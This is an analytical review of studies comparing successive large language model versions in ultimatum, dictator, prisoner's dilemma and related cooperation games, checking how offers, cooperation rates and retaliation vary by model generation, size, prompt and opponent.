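From GPT-4 onward, OpenAI's models offered steadily more in the ultimatum game but gave away less and less in the dictator game. GPT-5 offered nearly twice as much as GPT-4 in the ultimatum game, where the other player could refuse, and about a third less in the dictator game, where they could not. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave more than its predecessor in both games, but the increase was far larger in the ultimatum game.

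In both families, the newest model offered more when the other player could refuse, while the model before it offered less. That looks like an improvement in strategic reasoning. Only five of the ten models showed the expected pattern: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. Polachek and colleagues conclude that the other five don't understand the strategic side of the ultimatum game.

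The instructions could also explain the results. In the dictator game, they included only a brief note that a minimal offer would earn the proposer the most. In the ultimatum game, they included a long argument that a responder who wants money should accept any positive offer, so a minimal offer would again earn the proposer the most. A model strongly influenced by this argument would offer less in the ultimatum game even if it understood the rules perfectly. The newer models may have reasoned better about refusals, or they may have been less influenced by advice in the prompt. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also differ in that they reason before answering, which a later section discusses. The gap can't be a simple measure of ability, because GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest of OpenAI's four models, already had a gap of 13 points in the expected direction.

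The size of the stake could reverse a comparison between versions. With 20 rupees to divide, offers in the ultimatum game rose from 9 per cent with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 17 per cent with GPT-4. With 200 rupees, they fell from 39 per cent to 18 per cent. The human offers fell from 24 per cent at the lowest stake to 12 per cent at the highest, and among the models only Gemini 1.5 Pro's offers fell each time the stake rose. GPT-5's offers ranged from 42 to 50 per cent, varying less than GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

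Later OpenAI models were also less sensitive to some irrelevant details. Mentioning the 493 rupees lowered GPT-4's offers by about 15 points, GPT-4o's by 9 and GPT-5's by 4. Andersen and colleagues had found no significant effect of earlier earnings on people. In another variant, just before the final question, Polachek and colleagues repeated the instruction to respond as a human. This raised GPT-4's offers by about 15 points and GPT-4o's by 5, and left GPT-5's unchanged. The difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4o fell from about 12 points to about 2. GPT-5 still offered more than GPT-4, but by a smaller margin.

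Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 belong to the same generation but to different size tiers. Opus gave away 4 per cent in the dictator game and offered 20 per cent in the ultimatum game, while Sonnet gave 39 per cent and offered 37. A firm that switched between them could therefore see a larger change than one that moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The share Sonnet gave as a dictator also varied with the stakes. It gave exactly half in all 300 trials with 20 rupees and all 300 with 200, but exactly a fifth in all 300 with 2,000. When a model repeats itself like this, more trials at the same stakes add no information, and its average depends mostly on which stakes the researcher chose.

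Gemini 1.5 Pro's 2 per cent contrasts sharply with its answers in Xie and colleagues' ultimatum game, a large share of which were offers of $90 to $99 out of $100. Xie and colleagues interpret these offers as a strong tendency toward altruism. The two studies may have tested slightly different models, since Xie and colleagues used a model name without a date, and the advice in the Indian instructions surely lowered the offers. But the amounts Xie and colleagues recorded as offers may also have been the model's own share, in which case the proposer that appeared most altruistic in their study was the most selfish. A prompt asking for both players' shares would have removed this ambiguity.

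### Three kinds of proposer

Araujo and Uhlig did ask for both amounts, and discarded answers in which the two didn't add up to the stake. They gave six models stakes of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000, with 50 repetitions for most combinations. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the other player was either a person or another AI. A separate set of prompts asked for the lowest share the responder should accept. The prompts contained no persona and no advice about what to offer.

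| Model | Average offer | Average minimum acceptable offer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

Araujo and Uhlig sort the behaviour into three modes. In the rational mode, which they name after Spock from *Star Trek*, the proposer keeps nearly everything and the responder accepts nearly anything. In the human mode, offers are close to even and responders reject low ones. In the altruistic mode, the proposer gives away well over half.

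These describe behaviour in a situation more than types of model, since the same model can switch between them. Llama 3.3 70B gave away more than 90 per cent when it played for itself against another AI, but recommended offering about 20 per cent or less when it advised a person playing against an AI. Its average of 44.1 per cent comes from combining these extremes, although it looks very human.

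The two Llama models are the only pair from one family, and they differ in size as well as version. Which one was more generous depended on the setting. When they played for themselves against an AI, the 3B model gave away about 50 per cent of a mid-sized stake, and the newer 70B model gave away far more. When they advised a person playing against another person, Araujo and Uhlig's regressions imply offers of roughly 60 per cent for the 3B model and 18 per cent for the 70B model.

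Each tenfold increase in stakes lowered offers by 5 to 13 points in four of the six models: DeepSeek, Mistral and the two Llama models. GPT-5 mini's offers didn't change significantly, and Gemma's rose by about 6 points. Most models also offered more to people than to AIs. A selfish proposer would do the same, because people are known to refuse low offers.

The models' written explanations make the altruistic offers look less like kindness, because many described refusal as the main risk and recommended giving more to reduce it. Mistral, for example, advised a person to keep $1 and give $9 to an AI to be sure of getting something. In the 100-point example, a proposer following this advice would ignore its average earnings and give up almost all the points to be sure of a deal, even though nearly any responder would accept 50.

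Araujo and Uhlig at first suspected that RLHF was behind this generosity. In the abstract of another edition of the paper, they say the altruistic offers actually reflect the risk of refusal. The two explanations are compatible, since RLHF could have made the models overcautious, but they suggest different remedies. If the problem is excessive caution, telling the model how often responders accept might be enough.

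Some explanations also contained poor game theory, such as appeals to tit-for-tat in a game with one round. Araujo and Uhlig also count as an error the claim that an altruistic split is a Nash equilibrium, but that claim is partly right. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, and any split qualifies if the responder would refuse anything less. An altruistic split fails the stricter test of subgame perfection, because the responder's threat to refuse isn't believable.

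### How much money the proposers gave up

Araujo and Uhlig also estimate the share of the possible payoff that each proposer lost. They assume that a responder accepts any offer at or above a threshold t and refuses everything below it. The most a proposer can then earn is 1 − t of the pie. A proposer who offers s loses

(s − t)/(1 − t)

of this amount if s is at least t, and all of it if s is below t. For human responders they set t at 25 per cent. For AI responders they use the proposing model's own average minimum acceptable offer in the same situation.

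With a threshold of 25 per cent, an even split loses a third of the possible payoff and an offer of 24 per cent loses everything. This jump helps explain why GPT-5 mini lost 7.6 per cent when it played for itself against an AI but about 96 per cent when it advised a person against an AI. As an adviser, its average offer and average threshold were both a little under 1 per cent of the pie, so most of the loss probably comes from offers that missed the threshold by a fraction of a point and would have been nearly perfect if the threshold had been slightly lower.

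Llama 3.3 70B's loss of 96 per cent when it played for itself against an AI is more meaningful, because it gave almost everything away, which leaves it with little whatever the responder will accept. Araujo and Uhlig conclude that none of the models maximizes its expected payoff. That seems right for Llama and Mistral, but the evidence is much weaker for GPT-5 mini.

### Did alignment training make offers more human?

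*Is AI Becoming More Human?* (Gu, June 2026) reports a replication with five consumer chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro. Their average offers ranged from 30 to 47 per cent, a much narrower range than Araujo and Uhlig's 7.5 to 67.9 per cent, and no chatbot showed the extreme modes. Gu infers that alignment training, the part of post-training meant to make a model helpful and safe, has compressed behaviour toward human norms.

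However, the two studies did not test successive versions of the same models. Five of Araujo and Uhlig's six models were small enough to run on a notebook computer, and the two smallest made the highest average offers. Gu tested large commercial products. If small models give extreme answers because they reason badly about rejected offers, replacing them with large ones would narrow the range of answers even if alignment training stayed the same.

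The way the models received the questions also differed. The chatbots' built-in system prompts may have raised the offers, as some system prompts did in Einwiller and colleagues' dictator games. Gu's abstract gives the product names but not the model versions. The size of the experiment is also unclear, because five chatbots, four kinds of pairing, four stakes and ten repetitions make 800 offers, but the abstract reports 6,832.

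A deeper problem is that Araujo and Uhlig's models had already been through similar training, since all except DeepSeek were tuned to follow instructions. Araujo and Uhlig suspected that RLHF caused the altruistic extremes, while Gu credits the same kind of training with removing them. Both could be true if developers have changed this training, but neither study compares a model before and after it. GPT-5 mini is also a recent commercial model, and it made the lowest average offer of all.

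Gu argues that repeated rounds of RLHF lead models to behave as if they were human. Gu bases this on two patterns in all five chatbots. They offered between 4 and 25 points more when the responder was a person, and their minimum acceptable offers were between 11 and 26 points higher when they acted for a person. A selfish proposer would also offer more to a person, so the first pattern doesn't require a model to treat itself as human. The second is harder to explain by self-interest, because a responder in a one-off game gains nothing by refusing. But a model that had learned from published experiments that people refuse low offers would show the same pattern, whether or not it treated itself as human.

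The studies differ more clearly in minimum acceptable offers than in the range of proposals. Among Araujo and Uhlig's six models, only Llama 3.2 3B had a higher average minimum when it acted for a person. The average fell by between 0.4 and 11 points in the other five, but rose in all five of Gu's chatbots. Larger stakes lowered the minimum in all of Gu's chatbots, but in only three of the six earlier models. These results evidently reflect some difference between the two sets of models, which could be size, the system prompts or training.

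Polachek and colleagues provide a better test, because they gave every model the same instructions through programming interfaces, without a chat product's system prompt. The six models they tested in the first half of 2025 offered between 2 and 34 per cent on average in the ultimatum game. The four they tested from November 2025 onward offered between 20 and 45 per cent. None of the newer models made near-zero offers like those of Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K1.5, which fits Gu's idea that the extremes are disappearing.

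But the newer models did not consistently move toward what people did in the same situation. Andersen and colleagues' human proposers, who had read the same advice to offer little, offered 19 per cent on average. GPT-4 offered 23 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 offered 20, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 offered 37, 38 and 45. These last three offers were about twice the human average and near the 40 to 50 per cent that textbooks give for the standard game.

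## Cooperation rates from one generation to the next

Versions of a language model differ in how often they cooperate, as well as in how they divide money. Whether newer versions cooperate more or less than older ones depends on which models are compared.

### Three snapshots of GPT-3.5

The best-controlled early comparison is *The machine psychology of cooperation* (Phelps and Russell, 2025). It tested three snapshots of GPT-3.5 Turbo, from March, June and November 2023, on the same two games with the same prompts. The games were a one-off dictator game and a six-round prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player earned $7 for defecting on a cooperator, $5 when both cooperated, $3 when both defected and nothing for cooperating with a defector.

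Before each game, the model read one of fifteen role descriptions: three each for cooperative, competitive, altruistic and selfish characters, and three neutral ones as a control. One of the competitive characters was a "ruthless equities trader". Phelps and Russell combined every role with 30 random sets of presentation details, including the labels and order of the options, capitalization and whether the model had to explain its choices. They tested all three snapshots on the same 450 combinations, so the comparison does not depend on a single wording.

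In the prisoner's dilemma, Phelps and Russell tested each combination against four programmed partners. One always cooperated, one always defected, and two played tit-for-tat, one opening with cooperation and the other with defection. With three repetitions, two temperatures and three snapshots, the total was 32,400 games. They give this figure for the whole study, but it covers only the prisoner's dilemma, because the dictator game had no partner conditions. After dropping games in which the model refused to play or gave an invalid answer, they had 29,146 prisoner's dilemma games and 7,865 dictator games.

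Phelps and Russell had predicted that the three snapshots would cooperate equally often, but the data did not support this. They compared the snapshots' odds of cooperating, which are the chance of cooperating divided by the chance of defecting. In the baseline condition of their statistical model, the March snapshot's odds were 2.15 times the June snapshot's, and the November snapshot's were 1.41 times the June snapshot's. If the June snapshot cooperated 40 per cent of the time, for example, the March snapshot would cooperate 59 per cent of the time and the November snapshot 48 per cent. Cooperation therefore seems to have fallen and then partly recovered within a year. The recovery is less certain, since its p-value is about 0.002 and Phelps and Russell used a threshold of 0.0001 when they compared partners.

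The March snapshot's lead over June also depended on the partner, and was much smaller when the partner always defected or opened with a defection. In those cases, additional terms in the statistical model lowered the March snapshot's odds of cooperating by 28 to 48 per cent.

The assigned role probably mattered more than the snapshot. Across all three snapshots, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma averaged 34 per cent in competitive roles, 41 in selfish ones, 56 in the control group, 62 in cooperative roles and 67 in altruistic ones. In the dictator game, generosity on a scale from 0 to 1 averaged 0.03 in competitive roles and 0.44 in altruistic ones.

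The November snapshot also followed some roles more strictly. In altruistic roles, the two earlier snapshots cooperated less with uncooperative partners, while the November snapshot cooperated at least 75 per cent of the time whatever the partner did. In selfish roles, the earlier snapshots cooperated more with cooperative partners, but the November snapshot showed no significant response to the partner. Competitive roles don't fit this pattern, because only the June snapshot responded to the partner in those roles. In cooperative roles and in the control group, all three snapshots behaved similarly.

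Phelps and Russell describe two earlier studies. Horton told versions of GPT-3 to care about fairness or only about their own payoff, which changed the choices of newer versions but not of older ones. Lorè and Heydari compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in four games, which they presented as a meeting between chief executives, a conference on environmental commitments, a talk between rivals for a promotion or a chat between friends. GPT-3.5's choices varied with the setting. GPT-4 mostly followed the logic of the game, but in the prisoner's dilemma it cooperated at the maximum rate between friends and the minimum rate in the other three settings. Whether GPT-4 is more cooperative than GPT-3.5 therefore depends on the setting.

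### A comparison of 25 models

Affonso published a far larger comparison in April 2026. It covers eight models from OpenAI, six each from Anthropic and Google, two from DeepSeek and one each from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. Of the 38 games, ten are about cooperation, six about coordination, five about strategic depth (such as guessing a fraction of the average guess), four about risk, and three each about fairness, trust and negotiation. The other four are auctions or contests. Most games lasted ten rounds. Affonso used no system prompt, set the temperature to 1.0 and labeled the options with random neutral letters in random order, which guards against the letter and position biases described earlier. The data set contains 51,906 complete plays of these games and 826,990 decisions.

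In the first part of the study, 16 mostly small and cheap models played against each other, against copies of themselves and against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. Five trials were planned for each combination of model, opponent and game. In the second, nine larger models, which Affonso calls frontier models, played only against fixed strategies, with one trial per combination because they cost 10 to 30 times as much to run.

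Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso reports that the cooperation rate of OpenAI's models fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent across four generations, while that of Google's models rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent. The models differed much less in coordination, with scores from 0.62 to 0.85, and in strategic depth, with scores from 0.54 to 0.90. Affonso describes this as convergence on rational play, though similar scores in these games do not establish that the models have grown more alike over time.

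GPT-5 Mini defected in about 94 per cent of its decisions, a little less than twice as often as GPT-4o Mini, which defected in about 50 per cent. It cooperated about one-eighth as often. Affonso is therefore wrong to warn that a firm moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times more often. The figure of 33 is the ratio between the cooperation rates of GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano, a smaller model than GPT-5 Mini.

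The rates pool ten games, although Affonso sometimes labels them as prisoner's dilemma rates. The games are four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games, a shared resource that collapses if the players take too much, a restaurant bill that diners split equally, and the El Farol bar problem. In the El Farol problem, players benefit from going to the bar only if fewer than 60 per cent of them go, and it isn't obvious which choice counts as cooperation.

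Even the four prisoner's dilemmas are not equivalent. In the "harsh" version, a player gets 7 for defecting on a cooperator (T), 3 for mutual cooperation (R) and 0 for cooperating alone (S). This fails the condition 2R > T + S, since 6 is less than 7, so two players would earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating. In the "medium" version, defecting on a cooperator earns 6, and taking turns earns the same as always cooperating. A model that defects in these games is therefore not always giving up the best joint outcome. The pooling also weakens Affonso's comparison with the 37 per cent benchmark for people, which comes from one-shot prisoner's dilemmas.

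### The same results by size tier

Affonso presents OpenAI's decline as a single sequence from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano. But GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-4.1 Nano belong to the same generation, so the 23-point drop between them reflects a difference in size. The same is true of the change from GPT-5 Mini to GPT-5 Nano. Affonso's chart of changes between generations also includes a 30-point rise from Anthropic's small Haiku models to its larger models, which are not their successors.

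Sorting the models by size gives a different picture. The figures are percentages from Affonso's list of cooperation rates:

| Series | Oldest | Next | Newest | Opponents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI mini | GPT-4o Mini: 50.3 | GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5 | GPT-5 Mini: 6.3 | Models and fixed strategies |
| OpenAI nano | GPT-4.1 Nano: 15.1 | – | GPT-5 Nano: 1.5 | Models and fixed strategies |
| OpenAI larger models | GPT-4.1: 53.7 | GPT-5.3: 23.0 | GPT-5.4: 48.4 | Fixed strategies only |
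| Gemini Flash | 2.0 Flash: 8.3 | 2.5 Flash: 28.5 | 3 Flash: 56.8 | Models and fixed strategies |
| Gemini Pro | 3 Pro: 56.2 | – | 3.1 Pro: 35.7 | Fixed strategies only |
| Claude Sonnet | Sonnet 4.5: 69.0 | – | Sonnet 4.6: 70.9 | Fixed strategies only |
| Claude Opus | Opus 4.5: 70.4 | – | Opus 4.6: 71.5 | Fixed strategies only |

Cooperation rates fell among OpenAI's small models. The mini series fell 44 points, mostly between GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini. Chance can't explain a fall that large, because the series' 95 per cent intervals are at most about 4 points either way. The nano series also fell, though from a low starting point.

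In OpenAI's larger models, by contrast, cooperation more than halved from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.3, falling by 31 points, then doubled with GPT-5.4, rising by 25 points. Cooperation was about 5 points lower in GPT-5.4 than in GPT-4.1, with an approximate interval from a fall of 17 points to a rise of 7. A firm that skipped GPT-5.3 might therefore have noticed no change in the average.

Cooperation increased at both steps in Google's Flash series. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Google model in the study, cooperated about 20 points less than Gemini 3 Pro, with an interval from 7 to 34 points. Affonso cites Gemini 3 Pro as evidence that the increase went beyond the Flash models but does not discuss the drop that followed.

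The Claude models' cooperation rates look stable, changing by 1 to 2 points from version 4.5 to 4.6. The evidence for this is limited, because each rate is based on only 71 to 90 games. The interval for the change is about 10 points either way for Sonnet and 11 for Opus. The comparison also covers only two generations, whereas OpenAI's mini series covers three. Affonso tested only one generation of Haiku, so the data can't show a trend for Anthropic's small models.

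Reasoning may also account for part of the fall in cooperation in OpenAI's mini series. Affonso lists GPT-5 Mini as a non-reasoning model, but *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, described below, classifies it as a reasoning model. If GPT-5 Mini did reason before answering in Affonso's games, comparing it with GPT-4.1 Mini does not separate the effect of reasoning from that of the new generation.

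### Different opponents for small and large models

The two parts of Affonso's study are hard to compare because a model's cooperation rate depends on its opponents, as the earlier tit-for-tat example showed. The small models often played against other small models, some of which almost always defected. The frontier models played only against fixed strategies, several of which were forgiving or fully cooperative. In the earlier round of each recorded pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5's opponents cooperated 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5's.

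A rough correction is possible, because Affonso reports how often each model cooperated after its opponent cooperated and after its opponent defected. The average of these two rates estimates how often the model would cooperate if its opponents cooperated half the time. This table applies the correction to some of the main comparisons:

| Model | Share of previous rounds in which the opponent cooperated | Reported cooperation rate | Estimated rate with an even mix |
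| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 39.8% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 69.0% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 52% | 38.5% | 34% |
| GPT-4.1 | 68% | 53.7% | 37% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 56% | 50.3% | 43% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 32% | 6.3% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 56.2% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 35.7% | 32% |

The gap between Haiku and Sonnet shrinks from 29 points to 12, and the gap between GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-4.1 shrinks from 15 points to less than 3. Much of the apparent effect of size may therefore come from the choice of opponents. The drop from Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro also shrinks, from about 20 points to about 9, but the drop from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini remains large, at 36 points.

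Fixing the mix at one half probably overcorrects. A tit-for-tat opponent cooperates more with a model that cooperates with it, so a cooperative model partly creates its own favourable mix. The correction removes this real advantage along with the artificial one, and it also ignores the first round. With this correction, a player that perfectly copied its opponent's last move would score only 50 per cent. The true gap between Haiku and Sonnet is therefore likely between 12 and 29 points.

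The mix of games probably also differed between the two parts. Affonso lists thirteen fixed strategies for the prisoner's dilemma and three generic ones for any game. If each frontier model met all thirteen in the four prisoner's dilemmas and the three generic ones in the other six cooperation games, it would play 70 games, of which 52 (74 per cent) would be prisoner's dilemmas. The actual totals, from 56 to 90 games per model, are close to 70. When the small models played each other, the ten games had equal weight, so prisoner's dilemmas made up 40 per cent.

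This confounding of size, opponents and games also affects Affonso's claim that the developer is the strongest predictor of cooperation. The supporting table lists averages and ranges for each developer but doesn't compare the developer's influence with that of size or generation. In a calculation from the 25 published rates, grouping the models by developer accounts for about 40 per cent of the variance, while dividing them into the two parts of the study accounts for 36 per cent. The developer grouping has an advantage because it uses seven groups, three of which contain a single model and so fit that model perfectly.

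Other weaknesses affect individual rates more than the broad pattern. Each combination had only one trial, so a frontier model that happened to defect early against a grim trigger opponent had no second game to balance the result. Affonso planned to test other cover stories, goals and personas but did not run them at scale, so each game has only one basic wording. Ye and colleagues' change from prose to bullet points shows how risky this is. The model names in Affonso's list have no snapshot dates, so a developer could have changed the model behind some of them.

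Affonso gives 54,560 trials for the first part of the study but a total of only 51,906 for both parts. The trials listed for each model add up to the smaller number, with 47,969 in the first part and 3,937 in the second. The larger number was probably the number planned, in which case about 12 per cent of the planned trials are missing. They may be missing unevenly, since Gemini 2.0 Flash has 616 trials in cooperation games and Qwen 3.5 Flash has 262, although the design gave both the same opponents equally often. Alternatively, Affonso may have credited each game between two models to only one of them. Affonso also gives an average of 55.2 per cent for Anthropic, although the six Anthropic rates average about 60.

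These limitations could not plausibly make a stable cooperation rate look like a fall from 50 to 6 per cent, but they do mean that differences of a few points deserve little weight. The paper is also a preprint by a single author, but Affonso has published the data and code, so anyone could recompute the rates for the prisoner's dilemma alone and against a common set of opponents.

### When models write whole strategies

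In another group of studies, each model writes a complete strategy for a repeated game instead of choosing one move at a time. A program then plays the strategies against one another and lets the successful ones spread. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) used this method to test whether four newer models keep the bias toward cooperation that Willis, Du, Leibo and Luck (2025) found in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The newer models were GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

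Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the prisoner's dilemma and turned them into code. Zúñiga Bolívar repeated this with three kinds of prompt: a direct request for a strategy, one that disguised the game as a situation such as a trade negotiation, and one that had the model criticise and revise its first answer. Every strategy then played every other for 1,000 rounds, with the same payoffs as Affonso's standard version (5, 3, 1 and 0).

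The results fed a simulation called a Moran process. It starts with twelve agents, four of each attitude, and each agent draws its strategies from the set for its attitude. At each step, one agent makes a copy of itself that replaces another agent, and agents that earn more are more likely to be copied. The process ends when all twelve share one attitude. Zúñiga Bolívar ran it 500 times for each condition. The table compares the two newer models that had predecessors in the 2025 study with those predecessors. The first number in each cell is the percentage of runs that ended with only aggressive agents, and the second is the percentage that ended with only cooperative ones:

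| Model | Direct prompt | Disguised game | Revised answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 14 / 53 | 13 / 38 | 19 / 48 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 / 53 | 12 / 45 | 4 / 70 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 / 49 | 14 / 42 | 16 / 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 / 49 | 5 / 48 | 23 / 39 |

The remaining runs ended with neutral agents, which also cooperated with one another most of the time. The share of runs that ended with aggressive agents is therefore the better guide to whether cooperation broke down. Averaged over the three prompts, this share fell from 15 to 6 per cent between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Mini and hardly changed between the two Claude models. Of the four newer models, GPT-5.4 Mini had the lowest share of aggressive endings and the highest share of cooperative ones.

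This result doesn't conflict with the decline in OpenAI's small models, because it measures something else. The aggressive strategies that GPT-5.4 Mini wrote in response to the direct prompt cooperated in less than 3 per cent of rounds. They provoked retaliation and earned an average of 1.05 points per round, close to the 1 point each player gets when both always defect. GPT-4o's aggressive strategies earned 1.81. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive agents scored so poorly that they died out in the simulation, and the cooperative agents took over. A model whose aggressive strategies almost always defect can therefore produce a more cooperative population than one whose aggressive strategies earn more.

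The advantage also depended on error-free play. Zúñiga Bolívar repeated the simulations with a 10 per cent chance that each move would flip to its opposite. The average share of aggressive endings was then 23 per cent for GPT-5.4 Mini and 22 per cent for GPT-4o. For Claude, the newer model's share of cooperative endings fell by about 6 percentage points when moves could flip, compared with 13 for its predecessor, but the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-5.4 Mini is a small model, while GPT-4o was a flagship, so even the comparison without errors does not separate the effect of generation from that of size.

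The result reverses OpenAI's place in an earlier ranking. Zúñiga Bolívar reports that *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated most, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. In that study's donor game, a player can give up something to benefit another, and any reward comes later from other players who know the giver's reputation. Zúñiga Bolívar therefore suggests that a model's generation matters as well as its developer. However, the two studies differ in the game, the selection method and the size of the OpenAI model, and any of these could have changed the order.

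Rankings of developers by cooperation also shift between other studies. Zúñiga Bolívar cites evolutionary tournaments by Payne and Alloui-Cros in which Gemini models were aggressive and OpenAI models cooperative. In Affonso's data, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than any OpenAI model, while Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated less than most OpenAI models. Comparisons of how cooperative different companies' models are need to specify the versions and the game.

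Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic. The abstract of the February 2026 version of *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* states that more recent models tend to produce worse outcomes for the group when agents put individual gain first. The researchers asked six models to write "exploitative" and "collective" strategies, 512 of each, for three 20-round games with groups of 4 to 256 players. The games were a public goods game, a game in which enough players must contribute to prevent a disaster, and a game in which players share a resource they can exhaust.

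The comparison covers one model from each of six developers, so it does not follow any family from one version to the next. The three newer models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, and the three older ones were DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B. Besides age, the two groups differ in openness, reasoning and, in some cases, size. The claim about recent models is therefore weak evidence of a trend between versions, although the results show how much the models differ.

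In the public goods game, groups of exploitative strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5 earned the lowest possible payoff because every player defected. DeepSeek R1's exploitative strategies still cooperated enough to give the group a good result. Mistral 7B's exploitative and collective strategies hardly differed, so its groups did about equally well whatever the instructions. An older or weaker model can thus leave the group better off by failing to do what its user asked. Willis and colleagues also found the opposite effect in the shared resource game, where only Claude reached the best possible outcome at every group size when all the players had collective instructions.

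Willis and colleagues then simulated users who switch to whichever model and instructions earn the most. Users started evenly divided among the six models and two attitudes. The 64 best-earning agents of the 512 kept their strategies, and the others copied successful agents, with occasional random changes. In groups of 64 players, exploitative Claude Haiku 4.5 won all 100 simulations of the public goods game, all 100 of the disaster game and 98 of 100 of the shared resource game. The populations ended up with only 5 to 20 per cent of the possible gain in welfare. In groups of four, collective strategies won in the shared resource game, mostly from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

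In Affonso's games, which assigned no role, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8 per cent of the time and GPT-5 Mini 6.3 per cent. When Willis and colleagues asked for exploitative strategies, Claude's defected more consistently than the other five models' and displaced GPT-5 Mini's in most of the simulations. A firm that chose Haiku for its higher default cooperation rate could lose that benefit because of a single word in the agent's instructions.

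## Retaliation, forgiveness and defection in the last round

Two versions of a model can cooperate equally often and still play very different strategies. The difference shows in how each version responds to its opponent's last move. The reciprocation rate, P(C|C), is how often a player cooperates right after its opponent cooperates. The forgiveness rate, P(C|D), is how often it cooperates right after its opponent defects, and the retaliation rate is one minus the forgiveness rate.

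Suppose an opponent cooperates (C) in every round of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma except the third, when it defects (D). Three simple strategies would respond like this:

| Player | Moves in rounds 1 to 10 | Cooperation rate | Reciprocation rate | Forgiveness rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opponent | C C D C C C C C C C | 90% | – | – |
| Tit-for-tat | C C C D C C C C C C | 90% | 100% (8 of 8) | 0% (0 of 1) |
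| Grim trigger | C C C D D D D D D D | 30% | 25% (2 of 8) | 0% (0 of 1) |
| Always defect | D D D D D D D D D D | 0% | 0% (0 of 8) | 0% (0 of 1) |

A player that ignored its opponent and cooperated at random in 30 per cent of rounds would match grim trigger's cooperation rate here, but its reciprocation and forgiveness rates would both be about 30 per cent. If the opponent had never defected, tit-for-tat and grim trigger would both have cooperated in all ten rounds.

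The forgiveness rate can mislead, though. It is zero for both tit-for-tat and grim trigger, even though most people would call tit-for-tat forgiving because it goes back to cooperating as soon as its opponent does. The two strategies differ in how they respond to cooperation after an earlier defection, which affects the reciprocation rate.

### GPT-4 and two generations of Llama

Akata, Schulz and colleagues, in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play short repeated games against one another and against simple human-like strategies. They later added human players. In the 2023 version of the paper, GPT-4 never cooperated again in the prisoner's dilemma after its opponent defected once, as grim trigger would, but it did return to cooperation when the prompt mentioned that the other player could make mistakes. GPT-4's refusal to cooperate again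 therefore depended partly on whether the prompt suggested that the defection might be accidental, which would make it weaker evidence that the opponent would defect again.

A year later, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) compared two versions directly in *Nicer Than Humans*. They tested the 70-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, along with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each game lasted 100 rounds, and they instructed the model to get as many points as possible in the long run. Each opponent cooperated at random with a fixed probability, which ranged from 0 to 100 per cent across opponents. The researchers ran each pairing 100 times and showed the models only the ten most recent rounds.

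Llama 2 almost never cooperated with opponents that cooperated 40 per cent of the time or less. Above that rate its cooperation rose steeply, most of all once the opponent cooperated more than 60 to 70 per cent of the time. Llama 3 cooperated nearly 100 per cent of the time with an opponent that always cooperated, but less than 30 per cent of the time with all others. GPT-3.5 responded less to its opponent's behaviour than either Llama model. It cooperated in 20 to 40 per cent of rounds with opponents that mostly defected, and not quite every round with one that always cooperated.

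Fontana and colleagues also estimated which standard strategy best matched each model's moves. Llama 2 resembled grim trigger against hostile opponents and unconditional cooperation once the opponent cooperated more than about 60 per cent of the time. Llama 3 resembled grim trigger throughout, and a short calculation supports this match. Against an opponent that cooperates with probability a in each round, grim trigger cooperates in (1 − a¹⁰⁰)/(1 − a) of the 100 rounds on average. That is about 10 rounds when a is 0.9 and all 100 when a is 1, and Llama 3's cooperation jumped in much the same way.

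The new version was therefore much less forgiving, though the model size, prompt and opponents were the same. If anything, the prompt favoured the older model, because Fontana and colleagues had refined it until Llama 2 could answer questions about the rules and the history of play. Their description of Llama 3's play as exploitative is only partly right. The opponents chose at random and could not retaliate, so defection always earned more, and a truly exploitative model would also have defected against the fully cooperative opponent.

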